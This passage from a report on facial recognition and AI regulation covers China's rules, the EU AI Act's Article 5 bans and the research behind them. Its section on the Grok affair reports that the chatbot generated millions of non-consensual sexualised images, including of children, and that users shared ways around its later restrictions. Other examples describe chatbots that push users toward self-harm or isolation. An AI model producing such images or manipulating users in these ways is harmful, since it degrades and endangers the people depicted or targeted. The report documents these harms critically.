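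*China's First Facial Recognition Case* (China Justice Observer, 2021) reports that a district court ordered the park in November 2020 to delete Guo's photograph because he had agreed only to fingerprint recognition. On 9 April 2021 the appeal court upheld the ruling and also ordered the park to delete his fingerprints because it no longer used them. Both courts accepted that a park may collect fingerprints to speed up entry if visitors agree, and neither objected to biometric gates as such.

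Guo received just over 1,000 yuan in compensation and called a judgment that only ordered his data deleted "basically a waste of paper", according to Sixth Tone's *A Professor, a Zoo, and the Future of Facial Recognition in China*. Shen (2021) points out in *China's first facial-recognition lawsuit comes to an end* that the appeal court did not examine whether the park could keep turning away visitors who refused a face scan.

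In July 2021, the Supreme People's Court told judges to support residents who refuse facial recognition as the only way into their housing compound. General rules from the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security did not take effect until 1 June 2025.

### The facial recognition measures of 2025

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) prohibit businesses from making facial recognition the only way to verify identity if another method would work. Businesses must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who refuses. If the safari park switched its gates to facial recognition today, it would have to offer Guo another way to enter.

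The measures repeat PIPL's rule that equipment in public places must be necessary for public security. They also require an impact assessment before anyone uses the technology. Face data must stay on the device that captured it, unless the person separately consents to its transfer or the law provides otherwise. Once an organisation stores the faces of 100,000 people, it has 30 working days to register with the provincial CAC office. The measures do not apply to research or to training algorithms within China, which is generous to the companies that develop the technology.

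The final text is weaker than the August 2023 draft in at least one respect. The draft prohibited using facial recognition to analyse ethnicity or religion, as Hong Kong Free Press reported in *Firms using facial recognition in China face new rules, with some exceptions* (2023), but the measures now in force do not. Baker McKenzie's *New rules issued to further regulate application of face recognition technology* (2025) explains that the CAC changed the draft partly to avoid restraining the technology excessively. The deleted rule might have been the most valuable one for Uyghurs, though the draft's exceptions would probably have exempted much of what the police do.

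Known penalties are mostly small and fall on businesses. In 2021 a regulator in Ningbo fined three property companies 250,000 yuan for identifying visitors to their sales offices without consent, according to Biometric Update's *Chinese firms fined for facial recognition overuse, more city govts mull restrictions*. MLex's *Illegal facial data collection results in fine for business* (2025) reports a fine of 10,000 yuan for a Chongqing property company that collected facial data for marketing.

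In 2026 Chinese regulators stepped up their enforcement of data protection law in general. In April, according to China Briefing's *China 2026 Personal Information Protection Enforcement* (2026), the CAC and two ministries announced a national campaign against the misuse of personal data in apps, advertising, education, healthcare and other fields. In June the Shanghai branch of the CAC fined the travel company Ctrip 10 million yuan, a thousand times the Chongqing fine. But DLA Piper's *China's data regulator means business* (2026) attributes the fine to Ctrip's transfer of personal data abroad, not to misuse of facial data. Public reports do not establish how often regulators applied the facial recognition measures in 2026.

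### Who supervises the police

None of these laws exempts the police outright, so on paper, police who scan a crowd without good reason break the law. PIPL applies to state bodies, and Article 34 forbids them to process personal information beyond what their statutory duties require. The 2025 measures bind any "organization or individual" that decides how to process facial data.

The exceptions remove much of this protection. The police do not need consent to process personal data for their statutory duties, and under Article 35 of PIPL they do not have to tell people about the processing if doing so would hinder their work. Several rules in the 2025 measures, including the one on keeping face data on the device, do not apply where another law or regulation provides otherwise. The camera regulations do not require officers to get a court order before taking a recording. ARTICLE 19, in *What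 does China's new data protection law mean for users' privacy?*, welcomes some of PIPL's protections but argues that the law keeps them compatible with the needs of a police state.

Supervision is even weaker. The Ministry of Public Security helped write the 2025 measures and helps enforce them. If officers misuse a camera system, the regulations make a higher police authority or another competent department responsible for correcting and disciplining them. Prosecutors become involved only if the misuse is a crime. According to Human Rights Watch, the ministry answers only to the Communist Party and does not have to report its surveillance to any other agency. Human Rights Watch also believes that many, perhaps all, of the practices it found in Xinjiang violate Chinese law. If so, stricter wording would have done little to protect the people in the camps, because they had no independent court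 to turn to.

The European ban has the opposite emphasis, since it restrains the police and mostly leaves companies alone.

### Does unrest lead to more facial recognition?

Beraja and colleagues tested whether Chinese police buy facial recognition to control unrest, and whether it works. They used 9,267 incidents from 2014 to 2020 recorded in GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports. Only about a quarter of these were protests. The rest included public demands and threats such as calls for a boycott. From roughly three million government contracts, they identified those with 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies. Public security agencies had awarded 28,023 of these contracts.

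The first test relates purchases in one quarter to unrest in the quarter before:

*AI purchases (next quarter) = β × unrest (this quarter) + prefecture effect + quarter effect + controls*

The prefecture effects remove permanent differences between places, and the quarter effects remove nationwide swings, so β reflects changes within a prefecture. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. In absolute terms, about 18 more incidents led to roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, and the effect faded in later quarters. Agencies also bought more cameras.

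Something else, such as rapid economic change, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers isolated unrest that depended on the weather. On days when people were protesting somewhere in China, local thunder or rain influenced whether an incident also occurred in a given prefecture, and the police can hardly have planned their purchases around the weather. This method gave a larger effect, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The result held when the researchers controlled for local income and government revenue, a relevant check because floods or storms could affect police budgets directly.

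Whether the purchases reduce later unrest is harder to test, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could make the technology look as if it caused protests. The second model instead asks whether weather that favours unrest has less effect in places that already own more facial recognition:

*Unrest = β₁ × AI stock + β₂ × favourable weather + β₃ × (favourable weather × AI stock) + the same effects and controls*

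In the baseline estimate, a one-standard-deviation increase in favourable weather raises unrest by 0.918 standard deviations in a prefecture with an average stock of police AI. With a stock one standard deviation above the average, the increase is 0.691, about a quarter less. Where police had bought both facial recognition and many cameras, the effect of weather on unrest fell by more than half. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made a detectable difference.

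The evidence for the first effect is stronger than for the second. The estimate for β₃ is only marginally significant in two of the four versions of the model, and the stock of police AI, unlike the weather, was not random. Local governments that invested in surveillance may also have become better at keeping incidents out of the news. The researchers reply that censors generally do not target reports of local unrest, and that the results are similar for more and less sensitive incidents. They do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

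The study also found that repression helped the industry. Two years after their first contract with a police agency in an area with recent unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products, some of them commercial, an increase of 48.6 per cent.

### The public safety argument

The government justifies its cameras as protection against crime, terrorism and disorder. When China's State Council announced the 2025 camera regulations, it said they would maintain public safety while protecting privacy. Planning documents for Sharp Eyes are more explicit about protest. According to passages quoted by ChinaFile, people who move between regions can "band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally". The documents also treat violent crime and "mass incidents", the official term for protests and riots, as one problem.

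Cameras can help find a missing child or a murder suspect, so the police have good reason to want them. It is much harder to show that facial recognition has made China safer. The Ministry of Public Security publishes its own results, but national crime figures cannot separate the effect of cameras from that of an ageing population or of mobile payments, which leave thieves less cash to steal. The AI-tocracy study measures the technology's effect on unrest, not crime. Its data count a peaceful demand for a new policy as unrest, so a fall in unrest may simply mean that people are afraid to complain.

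The government points to real attacks in Xinjiang, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Urumqi. In March 2019 it announced that it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists there since 2014. Human Rights Watch says that outsiders cannot check such figures and that Chinese law defines extremism broadly enough to include "abnormal" beards. Even if every arrest was justified, the number is far below the estimate of up to one million people in the camps. Most of the behaviour the platform flagged had no clear connection to terrorism.

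### Four uses under the two legal orders

The two systems are most alike on private uses, where both rely on consent and necessity, and differ most on protests. China requires police permission for demonstrations, so anyone who joins an unauthorised one gives the police a public security reason to identify them. The table covers what the law permits, which in China can be less than what the police do.

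| Use | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A shop recognises people as they enter | Allowed only if necessary for public security, with signs; marketing requires separate consent | Outside the ban unless the shop acts for the police; the GDPR generally requires explicit consent or a specific legal basis |
| A housing compound opens its gate by facial recognition | Allowed, but residents who refuse must have another way in | Outside the ban if residents actively present their faces; the GDPR generally requires explicit consent, so residents need a real alternative |
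| Police compare passers-by with a watchlist | Allowed within the police's statutory duties; no court permission and no list of offences | Banned in real time, except for certain victims, threats and suspects, under a national law and with independent permission |
| Police identify people at a protest | No specific prohibition; police may use footage from public and private cameras if their duties require it | Live identification banned unless an exception applies; a later search of recordings is outside the ban but must be strictly necessary and respect the right to protest |

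## The other bans: face databases, emotion recognition, biometric sorting, crime prediction, manipulation and sexual deepfakes

Facial recognition needs a large collection of faces to identify a stranger. The police have photographs of people they have arrested, but a company can build a far bigger collection from the internet. Article 5(1)(e) restricts how anyone may build such a collection. The remaining bans concern what software may infer about a person, how it may influence people and, since 2 December 2026, the generation of sexual images.

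### Face databases and Clearview AI

Point (e) prohibits AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV footage. Scraping means collecting data automatically, for example with a web crawler. *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal agency that supervises AI in Germany, compares untargeted scraping to a vacuum cleaner because it takes in everything without targeting anyone in particular. The ban applies to any database that can be used for facial recognition, even if that is not its main purpose. Posting a photograph of oneself on social media does not count as consent to its inclusion in such a database.

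The ban covers a tool that gathers billions of faces from social media sites, but not a search of those sites for pictures of one missing child, because that search is targeted.

Clearview AI, an American company, is the obvious model for the ban. It sells the police a search engine for faces. An officer uploads a photograph of a stranger and receives matching pictures, with links to the pages they came from. European data protection authorities penalised the company before the AI Act applied. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not complied, and the Netherlands imposed €30.5 million in 2024. Sweden's authority fined the Swedish police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) in 2021 for using the service.

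Clearview replied that the GDPR did not apply to it because it had no offices or customers in the EU. The authorities disagreed, since the GDPR also covers foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. The AI Act has no equivalent rule and covers a foreign provider only if it supplies the EU market or its system's output is used in the EU. If Clearview really has no European customers, the ban in point (e) may not apply to it. The ban is more useful against a European competitor, or against Clearview if it returns to the EU market.

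It is also unclear whether the ban covers an officer who only searches such a database, because the text refers to the use of systems that "create or expand" one. If the crawler and the search engine count as a single system, the officer is using a prohibited system. If they are separate, only the company that runs the crawler breaches point (e), and the officer is accountable under data protection law, as in Sweden.

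### Reading emotions at work and school

Article 5(1)(f) prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the ban should cover only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. A call centre may not use webcams and voice analysis to track whether its employees are getting angry. The ban does not prevent it from using the same software on its customers' voices, because the customers are not at work. The ban also does not cover software that looks for angry words in staff emails, because the words are not biometric data.

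Fatigue does not count as an emotion because it is a physical state, so a camera may warn a lorry driver who is nodding off. But the agency's examples of illegal systems include one that monitors the attention of students or teachers. Both systems might track eyelid movements. A school system that detects drowsiness is therefore similar to one that detects boredom, but only detecting boredom clearly breaches the ban.

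Recital 44 of the Act cites doubts about the science as one reason for the ban on emotion recognition. In the 1960s and 1970s the psychologist Paul Ekman found that people in very different cultures, including an isolated group in Papua New Guinea, tended to match posed faces with the same emotions. Many commercial systems rely on this finding. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a research review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, concluded that faces are a poor guide to feelings. People scowled only about 30 per cent of the time when they were angry, and they also scowled for other reasons, such as concentration.

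Alan Cowen and colleagues defended a version of the older view in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021). They used machine learning to analyse six million videos from 144 countries and found that particular expressions tended to accompany the same kinds of events across the world. These averages are compatible with Barrett's findings, because an expression can be more common at weddings everywhere and still reveal little about what one employee feels at a given moment.

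The other reason for the ban is that employees and students can hardly refuse emotion recognition, and better software would not change that. A system that read emotions accurately would give employers even more power over employees. This also explains why the ban covers only workplaces and schools, although the technology is no more reliable in shops.

### Sorting people by race, belief or sexuality

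Article 5(1)(g) bans using biometric data to categorise individuals in order to infer their race, sex life, sexual orientation, union membership or political, religious or philosophical views. In one of the Bundesnetzagentur's examples, a social media platform breaks this rule by guessing users' sexual orientation from their photographs and selecting advertisements accordingly. An advertising screen that guesses a passer-by's age or gender does not breach point (g), because neither characteristic is on the list. The ban also does not cover a system that describes a crowd as a whole without categorising anyone in it.

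Researchers disagree about whether such inferences are possible. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski reported in 2018 that software could distinguish between photographs of gay and straight men on a dating site in 81 per cent of cases. Critics replied that the software had probably relied on glasses, grooming and camera angles instead of facial structure. A platform that infers someone's orientation breaches point (g) whether the inference is right or wrong. A wrong inference can also lead to someone losing a job or being put in danger.

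The more practical dispute is over an exception for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, which expressly covers law enforcement. Developers need such labels to check whether a system makes more mistakes with some ethnic groups than with others. But the wording might also let police filter a lawful photo archive by apparent ethnicity when looking for a suspect, which is close to the practice the ban is supposed to prevent. Still, the EU has a rule on this and China does not, since the Chinese regulator dropped its draft ban on analysing ethnicity and religion.

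### Predicting crime from a profile

Article 5(1)(d) bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits. The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

The Act bars the police from using software that rates a man as a likely burglar because of his age, debts, address and nationality. But if a house has been burgled and a camera recorded his car outside, they may use software to help assess whether he was involved. This second kind of software is high-risk, so it will come under the duties that start in December 2027.

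The word "solely" leaves room for evasion, because a developer could add one hard fact to a profile and claim that the prediction no longer depends on the profile alone. The Bundesnetzagentur reads the exclusion narrowly, requiring that the facts have a direct link to a crime and that the software support a human judgement instead of making the assessment itself. That rules out token additions, such as a parking fine. How this reading applies to a convicted burglar on parole is less clear. His conviction is a verifiable fact about a crime, but a prediction that he will reoffend may still rest mostly on his age and neighbourhood.

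Banks and other private bodies can also breach the crime prediction ban, for instance if they are legally required to detect money laundering and do so by rating customers' criminal risk from profiles alone. The ban does not cover predictions about companies or administrative offences.

Predictions about places also fall outside the ban on crime prediction. Police may use software that forecasts burglaries in a district on Friday night, because it does not assess any individual. This exclusion matters because such software usually learns from police records, which show where officers found crime, not where all crime took place. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a predictive policing algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. It would have sent officers to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested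 that both groups used drugs at similar rates. People in a targeted district may face more stops even though no system has rated them. If police then used the district's forecast to rate a particular resident, that would be profiling, and the ban in point (d) could apply.

The police platform in Xinjiang comes close to what point (d) describes, though its simple if-then rules might not count as AI.

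### Manipulation, persuasion and significant harm

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if two further conditions are met. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. That decision must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others. The provider need not have intended any of this, because the ban covers systems that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour.

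Article 5(1)(b) has the same threshold of harm but does not require a manipulative technique. It applies when a system distorts a person's behaviour by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A ruinous loan offer with fully disclosed terms could breach it if software targeted the offer at people already deep in debt.

Recital 29 describes significant harm as a sufficiently important adverse effect on physical or psychological health or on financial interests. A false countdown that makes a shopper overspend by €10 would not normally qualify, but a scam that empties a pensioner's savings would. The text also mentions harm to groups, which might allow an authority to add up many small losses, though no court has yet said so.

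Persuasion is lawful if people can see what is happening and still make up their own minds. Under the recital, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A shopping assistant may, for example, recommend a more expensive phone because the customer said she takes many photographs. The Bundesnetzagentur's examples of banned systems include a chatbot that encourages its users to harm themselves and, under point (b), a toy that urges children to complete dangerous challenges. A toy that challenges children to finish a jigsaw also takes advantage of their age, but it does not harm them.

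Harm is a separate condition, so even hidden manipulation can be lawful. The European Commission cites a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Users may feel unwell for a while, but the Commission does not regard this as significant harm.

The harm requirement is also the main point of dispute. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected to a similar condition in the 2021 draft because harm often builds up gradually, without any single event serious enough to meet a threshold. Under the final recital, harm can accumulate over time, but someone still has to prove it. If a companion chatbot makes a lonely man feel guilty whenever he tries to end a conversation, and after a year he has lost touch with his friends, it is hard to show that the chatbot caused this. Point (b) does not list loneliness either, so he would need to rely on his age, a disability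 or his social situation. Chinese rules address emotional manipulation by chatbots more directly.

### The Grok affair

None of these bans was much use when Grok began undressing people in photographs on request. Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX, and users of the social network X can give it instructions in their posts. In late December 2025 it gained a feature for altering images and videos. Harrison Dupré (2026) recounts in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that users soon discovered it would remove people's clothes. They produced millions of sexualised images, mostly of women and girls, and some showed women in violent or humiliating scenes. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* points out that users needed only ordinary photographs that people had posted online.

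The number of children affected is uncertain. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample of Grok's images, so it is an estimate, not a minimum. A sexualised image of a child also does not necessarily meet the legal definition of abuse material.

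Musk at first laughed at the images and praised X's user growth. In January 2026 xAI announced technical restrictions. In June *Wired* still found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Instructions for bypassing the restrictions were also publicly available. SpaceX, which was preparing to go public, estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

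The authorities had to rely on other laws. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation of X in January and could fine it up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. The European Commission is investigating under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In the United States, three teenagers in Tennessee have sued over Grok's images, and in November 2026 Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, alleging that Musk's companies deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users. SpaceX responded with a statement about protecting children.

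Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs new AI rules or should enforce the ones it has, and argues that the DSA should have helped prevent the affair. Michael McNamara, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Digital Omnibus, makes the case for a new ban in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). He says victims previously had to find an image and then seek a remedy, whereas a ban on the tool works "at source".

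*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) supports McNamara on this point. The researchers searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They found the names of 46 women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members, and four men. These counts include members whose names appeared only in search results or next to a link to an undressing app. The researchers found manipulated images of eight members, all women, that were still online. They argue that EU law has failed these women because it acts after the harm, relies on victims to report it and places the strictest duties on the largest platforms, while most of the material is on small sites.

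### The consent test

Article 5(1)(ba) bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video, audio or similar material depicting the intimate parts or sexual activities of someone who can be identified, unless he or she has consented. The consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". It must also relate to "that generation or manipulation", so a woman who agreed to be photographed naked has not agreed to a video generated from the photograph.

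According to the EU's recitals, a provider that designs a system for making intimate images of real people must also distribute it in a way that allows consent to be reliably collected and proven. A box the user ticks to confirm that everyone has agreed would hardly be enough, since the person in the picture never sees it.

The recitals explain what "realistic" means and define intimate parts as, notably, the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The table applies these definitions to a few cases.

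| Material | Within point (ba)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic nude made from a classmate's holiday photograph | Yes | She is identifiable and has not consented |
| The same classmate, realistically nude, on the surface of the moon | Yes | The person must look real; the setting need not |
| A cartoon of a naked politician | No | The body is not realistic |
| A realistic nude of an invented adult | No | No identifiable person |
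| A second nude scene of an actor who agreed to only one | Yes | Consent must be specific |
| An existing nude photograph with a new background | No | The change does not expose more of the body |
| A colleague in a bikini she never wore | No, if it covers her intimate parts and shows no sexual activity | Partial nudity falls outside |

The last row shows a considerable gap. Many of the requests to Grok asked for a bikini, and a realistic picture of that kind can humiliate a woman in front of her colleagues without meeting the definition. A picture of her in a transparent bikini would meet it, because the body beneath is exposed. The legislature wanted to protect uses such as virtual fitting rooms, where a customer tries on swimwear. It could have done so by requiring consent for sexualised images in general, but then it would have had to define "sexualised", which is much harder than listing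 body parts.

Article 5(1b) excludes from the ban changes to existing intimate material, such as a new background, that do not increase the exposure of intimate parts or alter the nature of the sexual activity. The examples in the recitals are adding a text heading and adjusting brightness. The brightness example could be disputed if someone lightens a dark photograph enough to reveal what was previously too dark to see.

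The ban on child sexual abuse material in Article 5(1)(bb) applies regardless of consent. It also covers entirely synthetic material, so no real child needs to be identifiable. The only exception is where national law provides a defence. The recitals mention police investigations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system produce forbidden material to check its safeguards. Providers need such tests to comply with the ban, but each member state's law determines whether the testers can be prosecuted.

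### Missing safeguards as part of the offence

A website that advertises an undressing tool breaches the new bans because of its purpose. Most systems that can produce such images, including Grok, are general chatbots. Article 5(1a) covers their providers if two conditions hold. The forbidden material must be a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome that a user can obtain without significant technical modification. The system must also lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this outcome and correct misuse that the provider observes or learns about.

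An image generator that produces one nude by accident probably fails the first condition, because the result is not reproducible. Grok in early January 2026 would have met it easily, since users needed only a photograph and a sentence. As for safeguards, the recitals list several possibilities:

- removing abusive material from the training data and training the model to refuse;
- filtering users' requests and the finished images;
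- detecting abuse and letting people report it.

The provider need not adopt all of them. Its measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They must also withstand foreseeable attempts to bypass them. That last requirement would have been a problem for xAI after its January restrictions if the instructions that *Wired* found really worked. The images still on Grok's website in June are weaker evidence, because they could date from before the restrictions, and Article 5 concerns generating images, not hosting them.

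Unlike the original eight bans, Article 5(1a) on sexual deepfakes makes the absence of safeguards an offence. A provider can therefore break the law by releasing an unprotected image generator before any user has made a forbidden picture with it. By contrast, when an employer misuses a general chatbot to read its staff's emotions, the employer breaches point (f). The European Commission expects the chatbot's provider to build in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, but only in its non-binding Guidelines.

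Conversely, the same generator is lawful if it has good safeguards. Under the Act, risk management usually cannot make a prohibited practice lawful. Here the legislature has in effect imposed a safety duty like those for high-risk systems, but with the penalties of a ban. This makes sense for general systems, because banning every model that can draw a naked body would have removed most image generators from the market.

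It also makes the law less certain. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while the recitals accept measures that sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The difference matters because even large companies' safeguards can fail. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude images of real people, but users can get round the blocks. The standard also rises with the state of the art, so a system that complies today may be illegal in two years if its provider does not update its safeguards. The Commission's draft guidelines on the two bans, published on 2 December 2026, are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

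Open models are the hardest case. Once a developer has published a model such as Stable Diffusion, anyone can run it on their own computer and remove its safeguards. AlgorithmWatch, a German civil society group, warned that holding developers liable for every conceivable misuse would paralyse open research and leave the market to a few large companies. According to Köver, the new rules address this concern because someone who deliberately removes the safeguards has created a new system and is responsible for it. The official text is less explicit. It exempts the original developer if the misuse requires "significant technical modification", and it requires only corrections that are reasonable given how the developer released the model. The courts will have to decide whether a modification is still significant when anyone can download it ready-made.

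Deployers are liable only for what they set out to make, so a design studio that uses a poorly protected generator for furniture catalogues does not violate the ban if a nude appears by accident. A teenager who uses an app at home to make a fake nude of a classmate is normally not a deployer, because the use is personal, so the ban applies only to the company behind the app. The teenager may still face criminal charges. An EU directive on violence against women requires member states to make it a crime to publish such images without consent, but they have until June 2027 to comply.

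### The first days of the new bans

NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still online in the EU the day the bans took effect, according to research commissioned by the Greens in the European Parliament. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only one that appeared to have gone offline was subject to Estonian law. A single afternoon is too early to judge a ban, but the finding is consistent with the warning by Shultz and colleagues that many such sites operate from outside the EU.

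On 2 December the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the spread of undressing apps, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. It made these requests under the DSA because an app store or search engine that only leads users to a forbidden system is not that system's provider. Nor are what Shultz and colleagues call gateway sites, which place a politician's portrait and biography next to a link to an undressing app. They found 22 members of the European Parliament on such pages and want the rules to cover these sites.

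## The argument for banning rather than regulating, and the objections

The European Union could have treated social scoring and live facial recognition as high-risk uses. It banned them instead, and gave its reasons in recitals 28 to 33 of the AI Act, part of the explanatory text before the articles. The recitals are not a formal argument, but one can reconstruct one from them:

1. Some uses of AI violate dignity, equality or freedom by their nature.
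2. People who know that the police may identify them are less likely to join a lawful protest.
3. Recognition errors affect some groups more than others.
4. Safeguards cannot repair these harms, partly because a live system leaves little time to check a result.
5. The law must therefore ban these uses, except where an important public interest outweighs the risks.

The points about deterrence, error and safeguards come from recital 32, which concerns only live identification by police. The case against social scoring rests mostly on dignity and equality, and the case against manipulation on people's freedom to decide for themselves. Recital 30, on biometric categorisation, gives no reason beyond the general appeal to EU values in recital 28.

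### Wrong by nature or wrong on balance

Recital 28 describes the prohibited practices as contrary to dignity, freedom and equality. The text on the European Commission's *Recital 31* page is more cautious, stating that social scoring "may lead to discriminatory outcomes" and may violate dignity. If social scoring were wrong by nature, it would always violate dignity. The ban follows the more cautious wording, since it applies only if a score leads to treatment that is out of context, unjustified or disproportionate. Defining "social scoring" to include such treatment would make the claim that it is wrong by nature nearly circular, because nobody defends unjustified treatment.

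The best argument that live facial recognition is inherently wrong is that it checks everyone without a reason. An officer who asks a man for his papers normally has to explain why she chose him, whereas a camera compares thousands of people with a watchlist although nothing connects them to a crime. Yet airport staff also search everyone, and few passengers regard this as an attack on their dignity. Recital 33 also allows live identification where the importance of the aim "outweighs the risks". If lawmakers had considered the practice inherently wrong, as they do torture, they would not have weighed its risks against its aims.

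Most people seem to weigh it too. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports that 88 per cent of 3,920 people surveyed in England and Wales considered live recognition of criminal suspects at least sometimes acceptable. Only 8 per cent said it was never acceptable, and 54 per cent of these opponents accepted it for murder when asked about particular crimes. This does not refute the premise, because majority support cannot remove a minority's rights. But the argument for a ban is more convincing if it rests on the harms the practice causes.

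### Does the prospect of identification deter people?

According to the European Commission's *Recital 32* page, live identification may create "a feeling of constant surveillance" and indirectly discourage people from assembling. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in *Glukhin v Russia* that using facial recognition against peaceful protesters can have a chilling effect. Neither text measures this effect, and few researchers have studied how facial recognition affects protest.

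*Facial Recognition Technology and Voter Turnout* (Allie, 2023) covers the nearest experiment, a pilot in which an Indian state installed facial recognition at randomly selected polling stations for a local election in January 2020. Turnout was 6.7 percentage points lower at those stations, and Allie found some evidence of a larger fall where more Muslims voted. Because the stations were selected at random, the technology probably caused the difference, but not necessarily through fear, since queues or fewer fraudulent votes could also reduce turnout.

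Xu (2023), in *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, studied digital surveillance more generally in an experiment with 539 students at two Chinese universities in March 2019. They imagined that their university had moved them to a worse dormitory and that students were planning a complaint to the Ministry of Education. The main results come from 353 students who answered questions both before and after reading about the university's methods. Those who read that it monitored students digitally became less willing to take part, by 0.28 points on a four-point scale, than those who read that it could not know who participated. They also lowered their estimate of how many others would join by 15.8 percentage points, from an average of about 44 per cent. Xu concludes that surveillance keeps people away largely because it makes them expect few others to join.

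Karpa (2026), in *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies*, found a smaller effect in an online experiment with 5,025 people in Kazakhstan. A reminder that the government could access their online activity reduced answers to sensitive political questions by about three percentage points. The reduction was about six points among people who followed foreign media and about one point among the others. In a six-week experiment with 827 people, Festic, Büchi and colleagues found that repeated accounts of data surveillance made participants less comfortable about sharing opinions online.

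It is uncertain how far this applies to a European street. In the Home Office survey, 67 per cent said that live facial recognition would not affect whether they entered an area. Seventeen per cent would consider avoiding it or spending less time there, 4 per cent would avoid it completely, and 8 per cent would be more willing to go. Members of ethnic minorities were more likely to say they would stay away. These answers concern an ordinary public place rather than a demonstration, and people do not always do what they say they would.

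Fear also depends on what the police do with a match. OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political persecution, knows of at least 595 cases in which the authorities used facial recognition against dissenters, including 141 preventive detentions. Muscovites therefore have a much better reason than Londoners to stay at home out of fear.

Police can also use identification to reduce protest without frightening anyone, by stopping the organisers. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a 2026 conference paper, compares 136,330 protests in China with cameras visible in street-view images and with cities' purchases of facial recognition. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests. Cameras alone were associated with fewer protests only within about 200 metres, and were not reliably associated with a city's total. This fits the AI-tocracy study's finding that cameras without AI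 had no detectable effect, although the new result is only a correlation.

Some evidence suggests that risk does not always deter protest. *Political repression motivates anti-government violence* cites a survey of protesters in Russia, Ukraine, Hong Kong and Turkey, in which those who perceived greater risks were more determined to protest again, partly out of outrage. But the survey left out people whom the risk had already kept from protesting.

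The evidence supports the recital's claim that live identification may discourage some people, but does not show how many it would discourage in a democracy. The claim also supports a wider ban than the one in Article 5, because searching recordings after a march may deter people as much as live identification does, as Hungary's Pride law illustrates.

### One hundred thousand faces and ten wanted people

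Suppose police cameras scan 100,000 people, ten of whom are on the watchlist. The system recognises nine of the ten, and raises a false alarm for one in every 1,000 of the others. The police receive 9 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so roughly eleven out of twelve alerts point to the wrong person. False alerts outnumber correct ones, despite the low error rate, because so few of the people scanned are on the watchlist.

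*Share of alerts that are correct = correct alerts ÷ (correct alerts + false-alarm rate × people not on the watchlist)*

The result therefore depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (assumed) | 9 | About 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 6,000 (British laboratory test, 2023) | 9 | About 17 | 35% |
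| 1 in 300,000 (London, 2024–25) | 9 | About 0.3 | 96% |

The middle row comes from the National Physical Laboratory, a British government institute, which tested the software used by London's police. With a watchlist of 10,000 people and a fairly permissive threshold, the software found 89 per cent of the people it should have found. The police have since chosen a stricter threshold.

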